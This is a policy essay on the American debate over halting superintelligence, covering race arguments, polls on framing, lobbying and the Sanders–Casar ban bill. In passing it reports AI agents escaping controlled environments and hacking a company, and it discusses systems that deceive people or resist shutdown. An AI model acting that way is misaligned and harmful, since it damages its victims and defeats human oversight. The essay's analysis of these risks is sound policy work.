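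Gan's model showed that a government terrified of a race cannot credibly threaten to resume it. Deterrence by sabotage could solve this problem, because wrecking a rival's training run would make such a government safer, which makes the threat credible.

However, the threat depends on spies identifying the right project in time. Automated AI research could run in the same data centers as ordinary services, and nobody has agreed how much of it would justify an attack. A government could start a war with a nuclear power by attacking a harmless project too early, or wait until it was too late to stop a dangerous one. Americans who worry about sovereignty may also dislike a plan that deliberately leaves their own data centers open to Chinese sabotage.

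Hendrycks and colleagues' objection to a moratorium is also weaker than it appears. They argue that a treaty would be ineffective without verification, but they would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the developer was complying, without revealing any secrets. If governments can use such inspections to distinguish a dangerous project from a chatbot service, they could also use them to verify a halt.

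The remaining disagreement is mostly about enforcement, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. ControlAI already claims a right of self-defense against countries that pursue superintelligence. A senator persuaded by *Superintelligence Strategy* might therefore support something close to a halt, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

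### A government project

Another response is for the government, rather than the companies, to build superintelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, considers what a national project would need, including protection from Chinese spies and saboteurs.

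Supporters of such a project can borrow many of the advocates' arguments. If private companies cannot contain their agents, the government shouldn't leave those companies in charge of more powerful agents. If a superintelligence could overpower the state, the state has good reason to own it. A single project would also end the race among American companies, and its managers could pause for safety work without losing customers to a competitor. The project makes sense only if engineers can learn to control a superintelligence, but supporters can say that a well-guarded government laboratory has the best chance of learning how.

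Hendrycks and colleagues oppose this plan at least as strongly as they oppose a moratorium. They imagine the government sending AI chips to a compound in the desert, where many of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Like Katzke and Futerman, they doubt that the government could hide such a project or that China would wait for it to succeed. China might sabotage the project or overtake it. If neither happened, the Americans might lose control of their system, or they might control it but gain no decisive advantage and still enrage Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues think extreme escalation is the typical outcome.

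A state project would also concentrate power in the way that worried Katzke and Futerman, because the president would command the superintelligence directly. Yet many officials would find the project easier to accept than a halt, because they would get a budget and a chance of winning instead of having to give up a possible weapon and depend on inspectors.

### Safety rules as a favor to big companies

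Some opponents distrust the people who warn about the danger. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, several Republicans questioned their motives, according to the Los Angeles Times. David Sacks, the former chief White House adviser on AI, said he supported companies that found their unreleased models scary enough to slow down voluntarily. That would leave the companies to decide whether to slow down and to bear the cost if they did.

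Cruz makes an economic version of the complaint, warning in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* against a patchwork of heavy regulation that only the big technology companies, with their "armies of lawyers and lobbyists", could navigate. A small company may need as many lawyers as a large one to comply with the same rule, so regulation can protect the companies it is meant to restrain. A halt on MIRI's terms might protect the large companies even more, since no newcomer could train anything to match their existing models.

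It would be strange for AI companies to seek a halt as a favor, because they have attracted investors by promising better models, which a halt would prevent them from delivering. Their leaders asked only for a slower pace, which is easier to explain by self-interest. Doubt about the companies' motives also doesn't remove the evidence of danger, since the America First Policy Institute, which wants America to win the race, has published an account of the same break-ins.

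### Why a security threat need not lead to a halt

Cruz, the America First Policy Institute and Hendrycks and colleagues all treat AI as a national security issue, and none proposes a negotiated halt. Securitization, a theory from international relations, helps explain why. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, defines it as presenting something as a threat to survival so that an audience will accept emergency measures outside normal politics.

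If an advocate persuades American leaders that superintelligence could decide the fate of the nation, they may reasonably conclude that the nation needs one. Accepting that there is an emergency doesn't settle how to respond, and much of that decision falls to presidents, generals and intelligence agencies, who have far more experience with secret weapons programs than with giving up a technology.

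Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how senior Biden officials grew concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI) after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Many people in policy circles came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate the others permanently. The administration was already restricting China's access to advanced chips, and one of the people Transformer links to those controls had researched existential risk at Oxford. The officials took AGI as seriously as advocates of a halt would want, but their strategy was to keep China from getting it first.

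Calling superintelligence a security threat therefore does not by itself support a halt. Advocates also have to show that nobody could control the system and that the United States could get China to stop. People who expect engineers to learn to control it may prefer a state project, and people who expect China to keep going even if the United States stops will want to stay ahead. Stressing how powerful a superintelligence would be, without explaining why nobody could control it, may strengthen the case for building one.

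The opponents also differ in what might change their minds:

| Position | Preferred policy | What would make a halt more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| China must not win | Keep the American lead | A reliable way to make China stop too |
| Existing powers are enough | Better containment and security | Repeated escapes despite better containment |
| Rivals can deter each other | Threats of sabotage | Inspections good enough to enforce a treaty |
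| The state should build it | One government laboratory | Evidence that the state could not control it either |
| Safety rules protect big companies | Fewer rules and more competition | Evidence of danger from people with nothing to gain |

Better inspections would do little to change the mind of someone who thinks existing law is enough, and another escaped agent might persuade supporters of a state project that the government should take over sooner.

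### Where the race story came from

Critics of the race argument point out that AI companies helped create it. According to Transformer, American fears of losing to China began in 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

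Other companies also found the story useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was in trouble over its handling of personal data, warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that a proposed safety-testing law would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

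Two of the three people who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* had earlier argued for keeping America's lead in AI. Eric Schmidt chaired a national commission that warned about China in 2021 and called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had military contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement just after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to tell him that America had to win the "AI War". *Superintelligence Strategy*, which appeared that spring, warns that a government bid for superintelligence could end in disaster. Either their views are more complicated than the advertisement suggests, or they distinguish between winning at AI and racing to superintelligence.

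People have also used the idea of an AI race with China to justify both withholding chips and selling them, so legislators have reason to ask what winning would mean. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to keep China behind. Sacks and Nvidia later argued that America would win by selling its technology widely, and Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

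None of this shows that the story is false, since a company can profit from a true warning. Transformer also discloses an interest of its own, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. China's plans and actions are better evidence. Its main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on the American model would require.

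Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the origins of the race story, and he also co-authored the research behind Transformer's article, so the two sources do not independently confirm each other. The evidence also addresses only part of Cruz's argument. It suggests that Beijing has not committed to building superintelligence, but Cruz also worries that China's ordinary AI will overtake America's, which could happen even if Beijing cares mostly about factories and efficiency.

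### Whether speed buys security

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, tests the race argument by its own standard, national security. Abiri calls the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any safety rule the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it rests on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that being ahead without rules makes a country safer.

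Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri answers concerns about the cost of regulation by arguing that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD. Abiri also argues that deregulation would first make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually rush countries into deploying general AI they could not control.

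Abiri defends regulation, so the article only partly supports the case for a halt. Good rules may help companies innovate, but a ban on training stops that work. The safety argument applies to a halt much better, because a system that escapes harms the country that rushed to build it.

The shrinking gap supports both sides. If China catches up within months, a victory in the race doesn't last, and it makes little sense to give up safety for it. But the United States would also lose such a short lead soon after stopping alone, as Cruz says. And anyone who believes superintelligence would bring immediate dominance may think a lead of a few months is enough. Abiri's evidence therefore supports regulation now, or a halt that also binds China, better than a halt by the United States alone.

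### Whether slowing America would slow China

Representative Greg Casar of Texas answers more directly the claim that China would overtake the United States. He wants to pause the most advanced American development while Congress writes safety rules and the government seeks a treaty with China. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he says that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so an American pause would "slow China down as well".

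Some China hawks provide evidence for this claim. In FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), groups that want stricter controls on technology list the ways China is trying to catch up: smuggling chips, using chips remotely through cloud services, and carrying out distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers. They also list China's own chip production, which they blame partly on weak controls in allied countries. Another letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, cites reports that China trained its Kimi K3 model on restricted Nvidia chips.

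However, only some of this dependence helps Casar. Chinese companies could distill existing American models during a pause, but they would soon run out of new ones to learn from. Smuggled chips would keep working, though, and advanced chips might become cheaper and easier to get if American companies stopped buying so many. China would also keep its own engineers and factories.

If Gan and ChinaTalk are right that losing access to American progress would roughly double China's delay, Casar would have longer to negotiate than Cruz assumes. He would still need either a treaty or a way to resume development by the end of that time.

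FDD Action argues that Congress can slow China down by cutting off its access to the American chips and models it relies on, while American companies continue at full speed. This would give hawks the Chinese slowdown they want. David Feith (2026) made a similar argument to a Senate committee in June. He said that Anthropic's Mythos model had shown both the risks and the opportunities of advanced AI, and he focused on export controls as a way to preserve the American advantage.

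Casar objects that a longer lead doesn't help if the race itself is the danger. "No one can win the AI arms race," he said at an assembly in Washington in September, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Export controls may keep a dangerous system out of China, but they don't protect against one that escapes from a laboratory in California. A hawk who expects American engineers to keep control of their systems will still prefer export controls to a pause, even after conceding that China has been following America's lead.

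## What polls and framing experiments show

Polls can measure how many Americans support a halt. To find out whether the security framing would win more support than the cooperation framing, a pollster has to give each description to a randomly chosen group and compare the answers.

### Support for a ban

The poll question closest to a halt comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. For its *AI Principles* (2026), pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters in February whether they agreed that superintelligence "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on its safety and controllability, and until there is strong public support. Forty-five percent strongly agreed, 24 percent somewhat agreed, 9 percent disagreed, and 24 percent were not sure.

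The wording almost repeats the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, and it favors the proposal. Respondents saw no argument against a ban and no mention of China, and they had just answered several questions about keeping AI under human control. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when given no alternative. In the institute's earlier survey, Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds favored an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Roussel and colleagues base their claim that a moratorium has broad public support on a 64 percent figure from the same institute, though they add that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the figure.

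Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, got a somewhat lower figure in late September. It polled 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI for them as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Because the question was about companies, a voter who wanted the Pentagon to build a superintelligence could also have answered "oppose".

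The most useful questions come from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors safety rules and commissions its own polls. In June it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban, under which "building AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal until research proved them safe. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording and the results by party:

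| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 |
| Ban, or required guardrails | 21–66 | 26–64 | 18–69 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 82–8 | 84–8 | 83–8 |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55–26 | 55–28 | 49–33 |
| Export controls on AI against adversaries such as China | 64–16 | 61–19 | 72–13 |

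In the first two rows, the first number is the share that chose the ban. In the others, it is the share that agreed with or supported the proposal.

Voters strongly prefer the ban to no regulation, but they strongly prefer guardrails to the ban. The AI Policy Institute's own analysis, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), concludes that voters were rejecting unregulated AI more than they were calling for prohibition. That seems right, and it is a problem for advocates of a halt, because a senator who prefers ordinary safety rules can say that two-thirds of voters agree.

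Advocates can reasonably reply that the ban in the survey would stop every system more powerful than today's, so it is closer to MIRI's training limits than to a ban on superintelligence alone. The guardrails in the survey would also prevent AI "from evading human control", so respondents could choose safety from loss of control without giving up better AI. Advocates think nobody knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence. The survey did not raise this point, and a voter who agreed with it might choose differently.

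In other polls, too, the public favors slowing AI over stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed in September wanted to stop AI completely. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. The two parties answered the AI Policy Institute's question about smarter-than-human AI almost identically, perhaps because it is hard to defend building something nobody can control.

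### How many people fear extinction

Advocates also cite polls about human extinction, whose results vary widely with small changes in wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In a Politico poll the same month, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in the fall, only 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction, including 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

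These answers are compatible, because someone can be concerned about a disaster and consider it possible without thinking the risk is high. But an advocate who tells a Republican senator that most voters fear extinction should expect the senator's staff to find the figure for how many think the risk is high.

Fear also doesn't necessarily affect votes. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6 percent of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. The second figure may have risen after OpenAI's agents hacked a company in July. If it is still low, legislators have little reason to fear losing their seats for voting against a halt.

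### What mentioning China does

Two questions about slowing AI development illustrate how much mentioning China matters. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness, asked whether the government should keep its safety and data protection rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Eighty percent said yes, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, and 9 percent preferred speed. The question did not mention a foreign rival.

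Politico's pollsters asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that the public split, with Trump's voters particularly likely to prioritize keeping the American lead over China and other countries. Support for slowing down was lower than in Gallup's poll, even though Politico's question described a much worse danger. The two polls differ in other ways, so the mention of rivals may not explain the whole gap.

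America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, tested the effect more directly in a survey from 2024 or earlier. It asked people about AI policy, prompted them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked again. The share that wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent, while half of the respondents still preferred limits. The same people answered twice, so some may have changed their answers because they could tell what the prompt was for. A better design would have shown the prompt to only a random half of the sample.

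Change Research, a Democratic polling firm, found more resistance to the race argument when it asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules, and that even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, the firm had found that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Most people want both safety and the lead, so their answer depends on which one they are asked to give up.

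In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans cared more about competing with China than Democrats did. A possible reason is that most Republicans in Carnegie Endowment (2026) polling expected their own lives to get worse if China surpassed the United States in power and influence, while most Democrats did not.

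Many Americans also think the United States has already lost its lead. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36 percent believed China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12 percent believed the United States was. Among Republicans, the figures were 30 and 17 percent. Advocates who promise hawks that a halt would preserve the American lead are therefore appealing to a lead that few voters believe exists. Someone who thinks China is ahead may see a halt in both countries as accepting second place.

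In all these questions about China, respondents have to weigh an American slowdown against the risk that China gets ahead. None of the questions describes a halt in which China also stops and American inspectors check that it has. The results are therefore some evidence about support for the United States stopping alone, but much weaker evidence about support for the mutual halt that advocates mainly want.

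### Agreements with other countries

In a Fox News poll in May, 51 percent of voters said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49 percent said it should act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. This split is the clearest sign that cooperation is hard to sell to Republicans.

Republicans responded more favorably to the AI Policy Institute's question about shared safety standards, supporting the idea by 49 to 33. The question compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, and its argument in favor included the phrase "coordinating with allies". China appeared only in the opposing argument, as an adversary that would keep developing AI without restrictions. Republicans may like cooperation better when they hear that it is with allies, but a halt would require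 an agreement with China.

Advocates also cite a figure of 77 percent support for "a strong international AI treaty." Guerreschi, who runs a coalition that campaigns for such a treaty, uses it in a fundraising appeal without naming the pollster or giving the question, so it isn't reliable evidence.

A better guide is a University of Maryland survey about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Respondents considered arguments from both sides before they answered. The opposing arguments, including that limits on America and its allies could give enemies an advantage, convinced 60 to 64 percent. The arguments in favor, including the danger of weapons getting out of control, convinced 74 to 81 percent, and 74 percent wanted the United States to work toward the treaty. Many people can therefore take the fear of falling behind seriously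 and still support a ban. Support for halting superintelligence may be harder to win, because the technology could bring medicines and economic growth as well as weapons.

Voters who distrust China don't necessarily oppose all dealings with it. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that even respondents it classed as China hawks preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation, by 55 to 24 percent. Trade is very different from arms control, though, and most Americans in the same survey were skeptical about sharing technology.

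### Whether the security framing does better

The AI Policy Institute points out that Republicans are more supportive than Democrats of what it calls security and competitiveness framings, such as export controls, and less supportive of international coordination, such as shared standards. These are different policies, so the survey shows which policies Republicans prefer, but not whether describing the same policy as a security measure would increase their support for it.

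Some of the differences are also small. The survey's margin of error is 4.2 points for the full sample, and only about 340 respondents were Republicans. By a rough calculation, a gap between the parties has to be at least about ten points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 11-point gap on export controls is just above that threshold, and the 6-point gap on shared standards is below it.

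A proper test would take one clause, such as a mutual ban with inspections, and randomly assign people to read it with a security description, with a cooperation description, or with neither. Everyone would then say whether they supported it, preferably after also reading the race argument, which voters would hear in any real debate. Reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,600 people in each group. Detecting it among Republicans alone would take about 3,100 Republicans across the security and cooperation groups, roughly nine times as many as the AI Policy Institute surveyed. None of the polls above made this comparison, so they cannot show that the security framing increases support for a halt.

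In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment on a related question, published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told 2,000 Americans about competition between the United States and China over military AI. Some read nothing more, while others also read one of three arguments: that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, or that people should use AI for the good of all humanity. Only the warning about war had much effect. Among people who read it, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was about a quarter lower.

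This slightly favors advocates who start with the danger over those who start with common humanity. But the danger was a war between the two countries, not loss of control over AI, and the participants answered four years before ChatGPT was released. None of the arguments presented a limit on AI as a way to defend the United States.

### Analogies from climate policy and diplomacy

Climate change is the obvious comparison because campaigners have also tried to win over conservatives by describing it as a threat to national security. *A Public Health Frame Arouses Hopeful Emotions about Climate Change* (Myers, Nisbet and colleagues, 2012) tested this approach on a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans. The study randomly assigned them to read a news article about the risks of climate change to the environment, public health or national security, then measured their emotions.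 The health article was the most likely to produce hope. The security article seemed to anger people who already doubted climate change.

The security language was supposed to reach those doubters. They may have felt that somebody was using the armed forces to sell them a policy they disliked, and a hawk could react the same way to a treaty with China presented as a matter of American sovereignty. However, the experiment measured feelings about an article, and people can be angry about a problem and still support a solution.

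Later experiments had mixed results. Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden (2016), in *Red, White, and Blue Enough to Be Green*, found that conservatives became more favorable to protecting the environment after reading a message about patriotism, respect for authority and the purity of nature. Because the message combined these values, the experiment doesn't show the effect of patriotism alone. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple Reframing Unlikely to Boost Public Support for Climate Policy*, concluded that giving people other reasons to cut emissions, such as economic benefits, was unlikely to increase support. They didn't test a national security argument.

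Americans had argued about climate change along party lines for years before these experiments. Opinions about superintelligence are probably less settled, since a quarter of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's poll were not sure about a ban. Any framing, including the race argument, is therefore likely to sway more people. Opinions may not stay this unsettled if Republicans adopt Trump's view that the danger is a hoax.

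The security framing might also work better for some speakers than for others. Americans often say that only Nixon could go to China, because his record as an anti-communist protected him from the charge of weakness. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) tested this with survey experiments that varied whether a hypothetical president was a hawk or a dove and whether he made a conciliatory move toward a rival. Respondents had more confidence in conciliation when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see him as a moderate for doing so. The hawk kept his advantage over the dove even when the effort failed.

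By analogy, a halt might be easier to accept from a senator with a long record of opposing Beijing than from a peace campaigner giving the same speech. But the experiment supports recruiting hawks more than adopting their language, because it varied the leader's reputation, which takes years to build and which an advocacy group cannot get by changing its vocabulary.

All these experiments tested ordinary citizens, so their results may not apply to legislators, who hear from lobbyists on both sides, have staff who read the text of a bill, and have to consider party leaders and donors as well as constituents. However, *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens and found that the wording of a choice affected the politicians' willingness to take risks even more than the citizens'. The test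 described the same outcomes as gains or as losses, which is a simpler change than presenting a halt as security rather than cooperation.

Hawkish legislators may also ask for better terms. In 2010 the Senate approved New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, with the votes of 13 Republicans. The Obama administration presented the treaty as good for American security and backed it by promising about $85 billion over ten years to modernize the nuclear weapons complex. Most Republican senators still voted against it.

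## How the argument has fared in Congress

Advocates have argued for a halt mostly in private meetings with Congress, and their own accounts of those meetings are often the only ones. ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the extinction risk from superintelligence and the need for a worldwide ban.

That figure counts aides together with members. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza, counts them separately. In about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee on the job, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress, about 3 percent of the total, and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, so the post isn't independent, but an ally would have little reason to understate the number.

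Meetings are the weakest sign of progress in Congress. In describing its American work, ControlAI gives numbers for briefings and messages from constituents (some 195,000), but not for members who have endorsed a ban. If a member did endorse one, it would be hard to tell which argument had persuaded them, because ControlAI talks about extinction, national security and a global prohibition together. It wants the prohibition to cover American companies as well as "foreign adversaries like China".

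The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for binding safety rules, had a colder reception around 2024. When its staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research with congressional aides, they tended to get "blank stares" and a quick end to the meeting. The group guessed that winning a moratorium on Americans alone would take months of protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. It thought a smaller movement might be enough if there were very credible evidence that Britain, the European Union and China would all join, because fear of rivals pulling ahead was a major reason to oppose a moratorium. If this speculation is right, advocates would gain more from a sign that China was willing to join than from a better description of the policy.

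Some aides may have stared blankly only because they had never heard of the subject. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* quotes an American advocate who, in December 2024, visited at least five congressional offices where people were surprised to learn that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later the same advocate met a representative who did not know that people cannot simply read what a language model is doing. Aides are much less likely to find the subject outlandish since OpenAI's agents attacked a company in July 2026, so the Center's experience is a poor guide to how a meeting would go now.

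### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI has made much more progress in Britain, where García Martínez leads its work with parliamentarians. She gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to politicians in person. These took place in the United Kingdom, though some American advocacy material calls them congressional briefings. By May 2026, according to lgonza, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the others in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of those who did not support the campaign before a meeting signed.

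The signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also cite experts' warnings about extinction and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI. The statement does not mention a ban or China. Someone who wanted only licenses and safety tests could sign it in good faith, so the signatories have publicly repeated the security language without necessarily supporting a halt.

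Some British politicians went further. Members of Parliament called for a prohibition in debates in December 2025, and the House of Lords debated an international moratorium the next month. In March 2026 a group from three parties proposed an amendment, with 11 co-sponsors, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May. The amendment would create only an emergency power, which a government could hold for years without stopping anyone from building a superintelligence.

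This case is easier to make in Britain. The country has no lead over China to lose, so the race argument has little force there. Most of the companies that a ban would stop are American or Chinese, so a British politician can support a ban with little loss to the country and describe it as protection from AI built abroad. A British politician who supports the statement is also asking the government to keep its own promise, whereas a Republican who backed a ban in Washington would be opposing a president of the same party.

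The AI industry lobbies hard in Washington and London. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count García Martínez quotes. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters over roughly the period of ControlAI's campaign, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI. The campaign has mainly won over people outside the government, who can sign a statement without changing what the government does.

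García Martínez gives every party the same message, though she chooses different examples for different people. Party made less difference to her meetings with Conservative and Labour politicians than she would have expected. It mattered more whether a politician had, say, studied computer science or worked on environmental problems. Her rule is never to make an argument that the listener couldn't repeat to others, because politicians compare notes and stop trusting anyone who has told them different things. An advocate who followed this rule in Washington could open with American security when talking to a hawk, but would have to be as frank with the hawk about Chinese inspectors as with a progressive.

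Early on, staffers and members of Parliament warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than a hundred people did. This is slight evidence against replacing frightening language with the more respectable language of security. But everyone who signed had read both kinds of language, so the campaign cannot show whether either would have been enough alone.

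### Statements and letters

When Mark Beall told the House's China committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two races, some members discussed the danger of losing control of AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody should release such AI, whether American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe, and that he was working on a bill to that effect. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI, possibly the United States, might create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with.

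Tokuda's question included the security argument's central premise, that an uncontrolled system is dangerous no matter who builds it. She raised it in a committee that exists to compete with China, a modest success for people who had been making the point. But asking a question commits a member to very little, and Krishnamoorthi's condition that AI be safe before release is compatible with racing to build it.

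Members have since written letters about loss of control. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties urged House leaders in September 2026 to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, citing AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, Democratic leaders of House committees separately asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

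The letters put loss of control on the public record as something that has already happened, which no member could have done in 2025. The remedies they propose are quicker oversight and prompt reports. A member who wanted only better security, as the America First Policy Institute does, could have signed either letter.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Sanders announced his bill on September 3, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in the Senate on September 23, and Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* lists Yassamin Ansari of Arizona among the original House sponsors, and the law firm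 Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds Ro Khanna of California. Both are Democrats, and neither source lists a Republican sponsor.

The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, who would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones. Neither has become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted that this Congress had struggled to agree even on much milder rules.

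Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary from their announcement, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would have covered artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's president said on the day of the announcement that the company's new Astra model might qualify as AGI. The press release for the finished bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. This definition still includes systems that are not far better than people at nearly everything.

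A system also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". This comes close to writing the security argument into law. The ban would apply whether the system might seize power for itself or a company might use it to do so. Treating the fall of one government as the disempowerment of humanity is a little odd, but it would let prosecutors argue that a threat to the American state was enough. The earlier summary also included "undermining" the government, a term vague enough that an opponent could ask whether it covered a program that wrote political propaganda.

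The bill also covers less capable AI. According to Roll Call, it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's definition of superintelligence itself includes similar abilities, such as accessing secured computers without authorization and continuing to run after someone tries to shut the system down. The agents that broke into a company's systems in July could already access secured computers without authorization. Depending on how the courts read such provisions, the ban could apply to AI that exists now, which would make it much harder to present as a ban on one kind of future AI.

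The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, which generally means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Companies could keep offering models they had already released, but the ban on modification, read literally, would stop them from retraining a model to resist a newly discovered attack. A security official could reasonably object to that.

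A president who disliked the law could shorten the pause by quickly staffing the department with people who favored light rules, or could unintentionally prolong it by neglecting the department. Sponsors who distrust the present administration as much as Sanders does are taking a considerable risk in letting it build the agency that would decide when companies may start again.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The press release compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison suits the security framing because Americans already accept that a private company may not build a nuclear bomb, even if its other work is useful.

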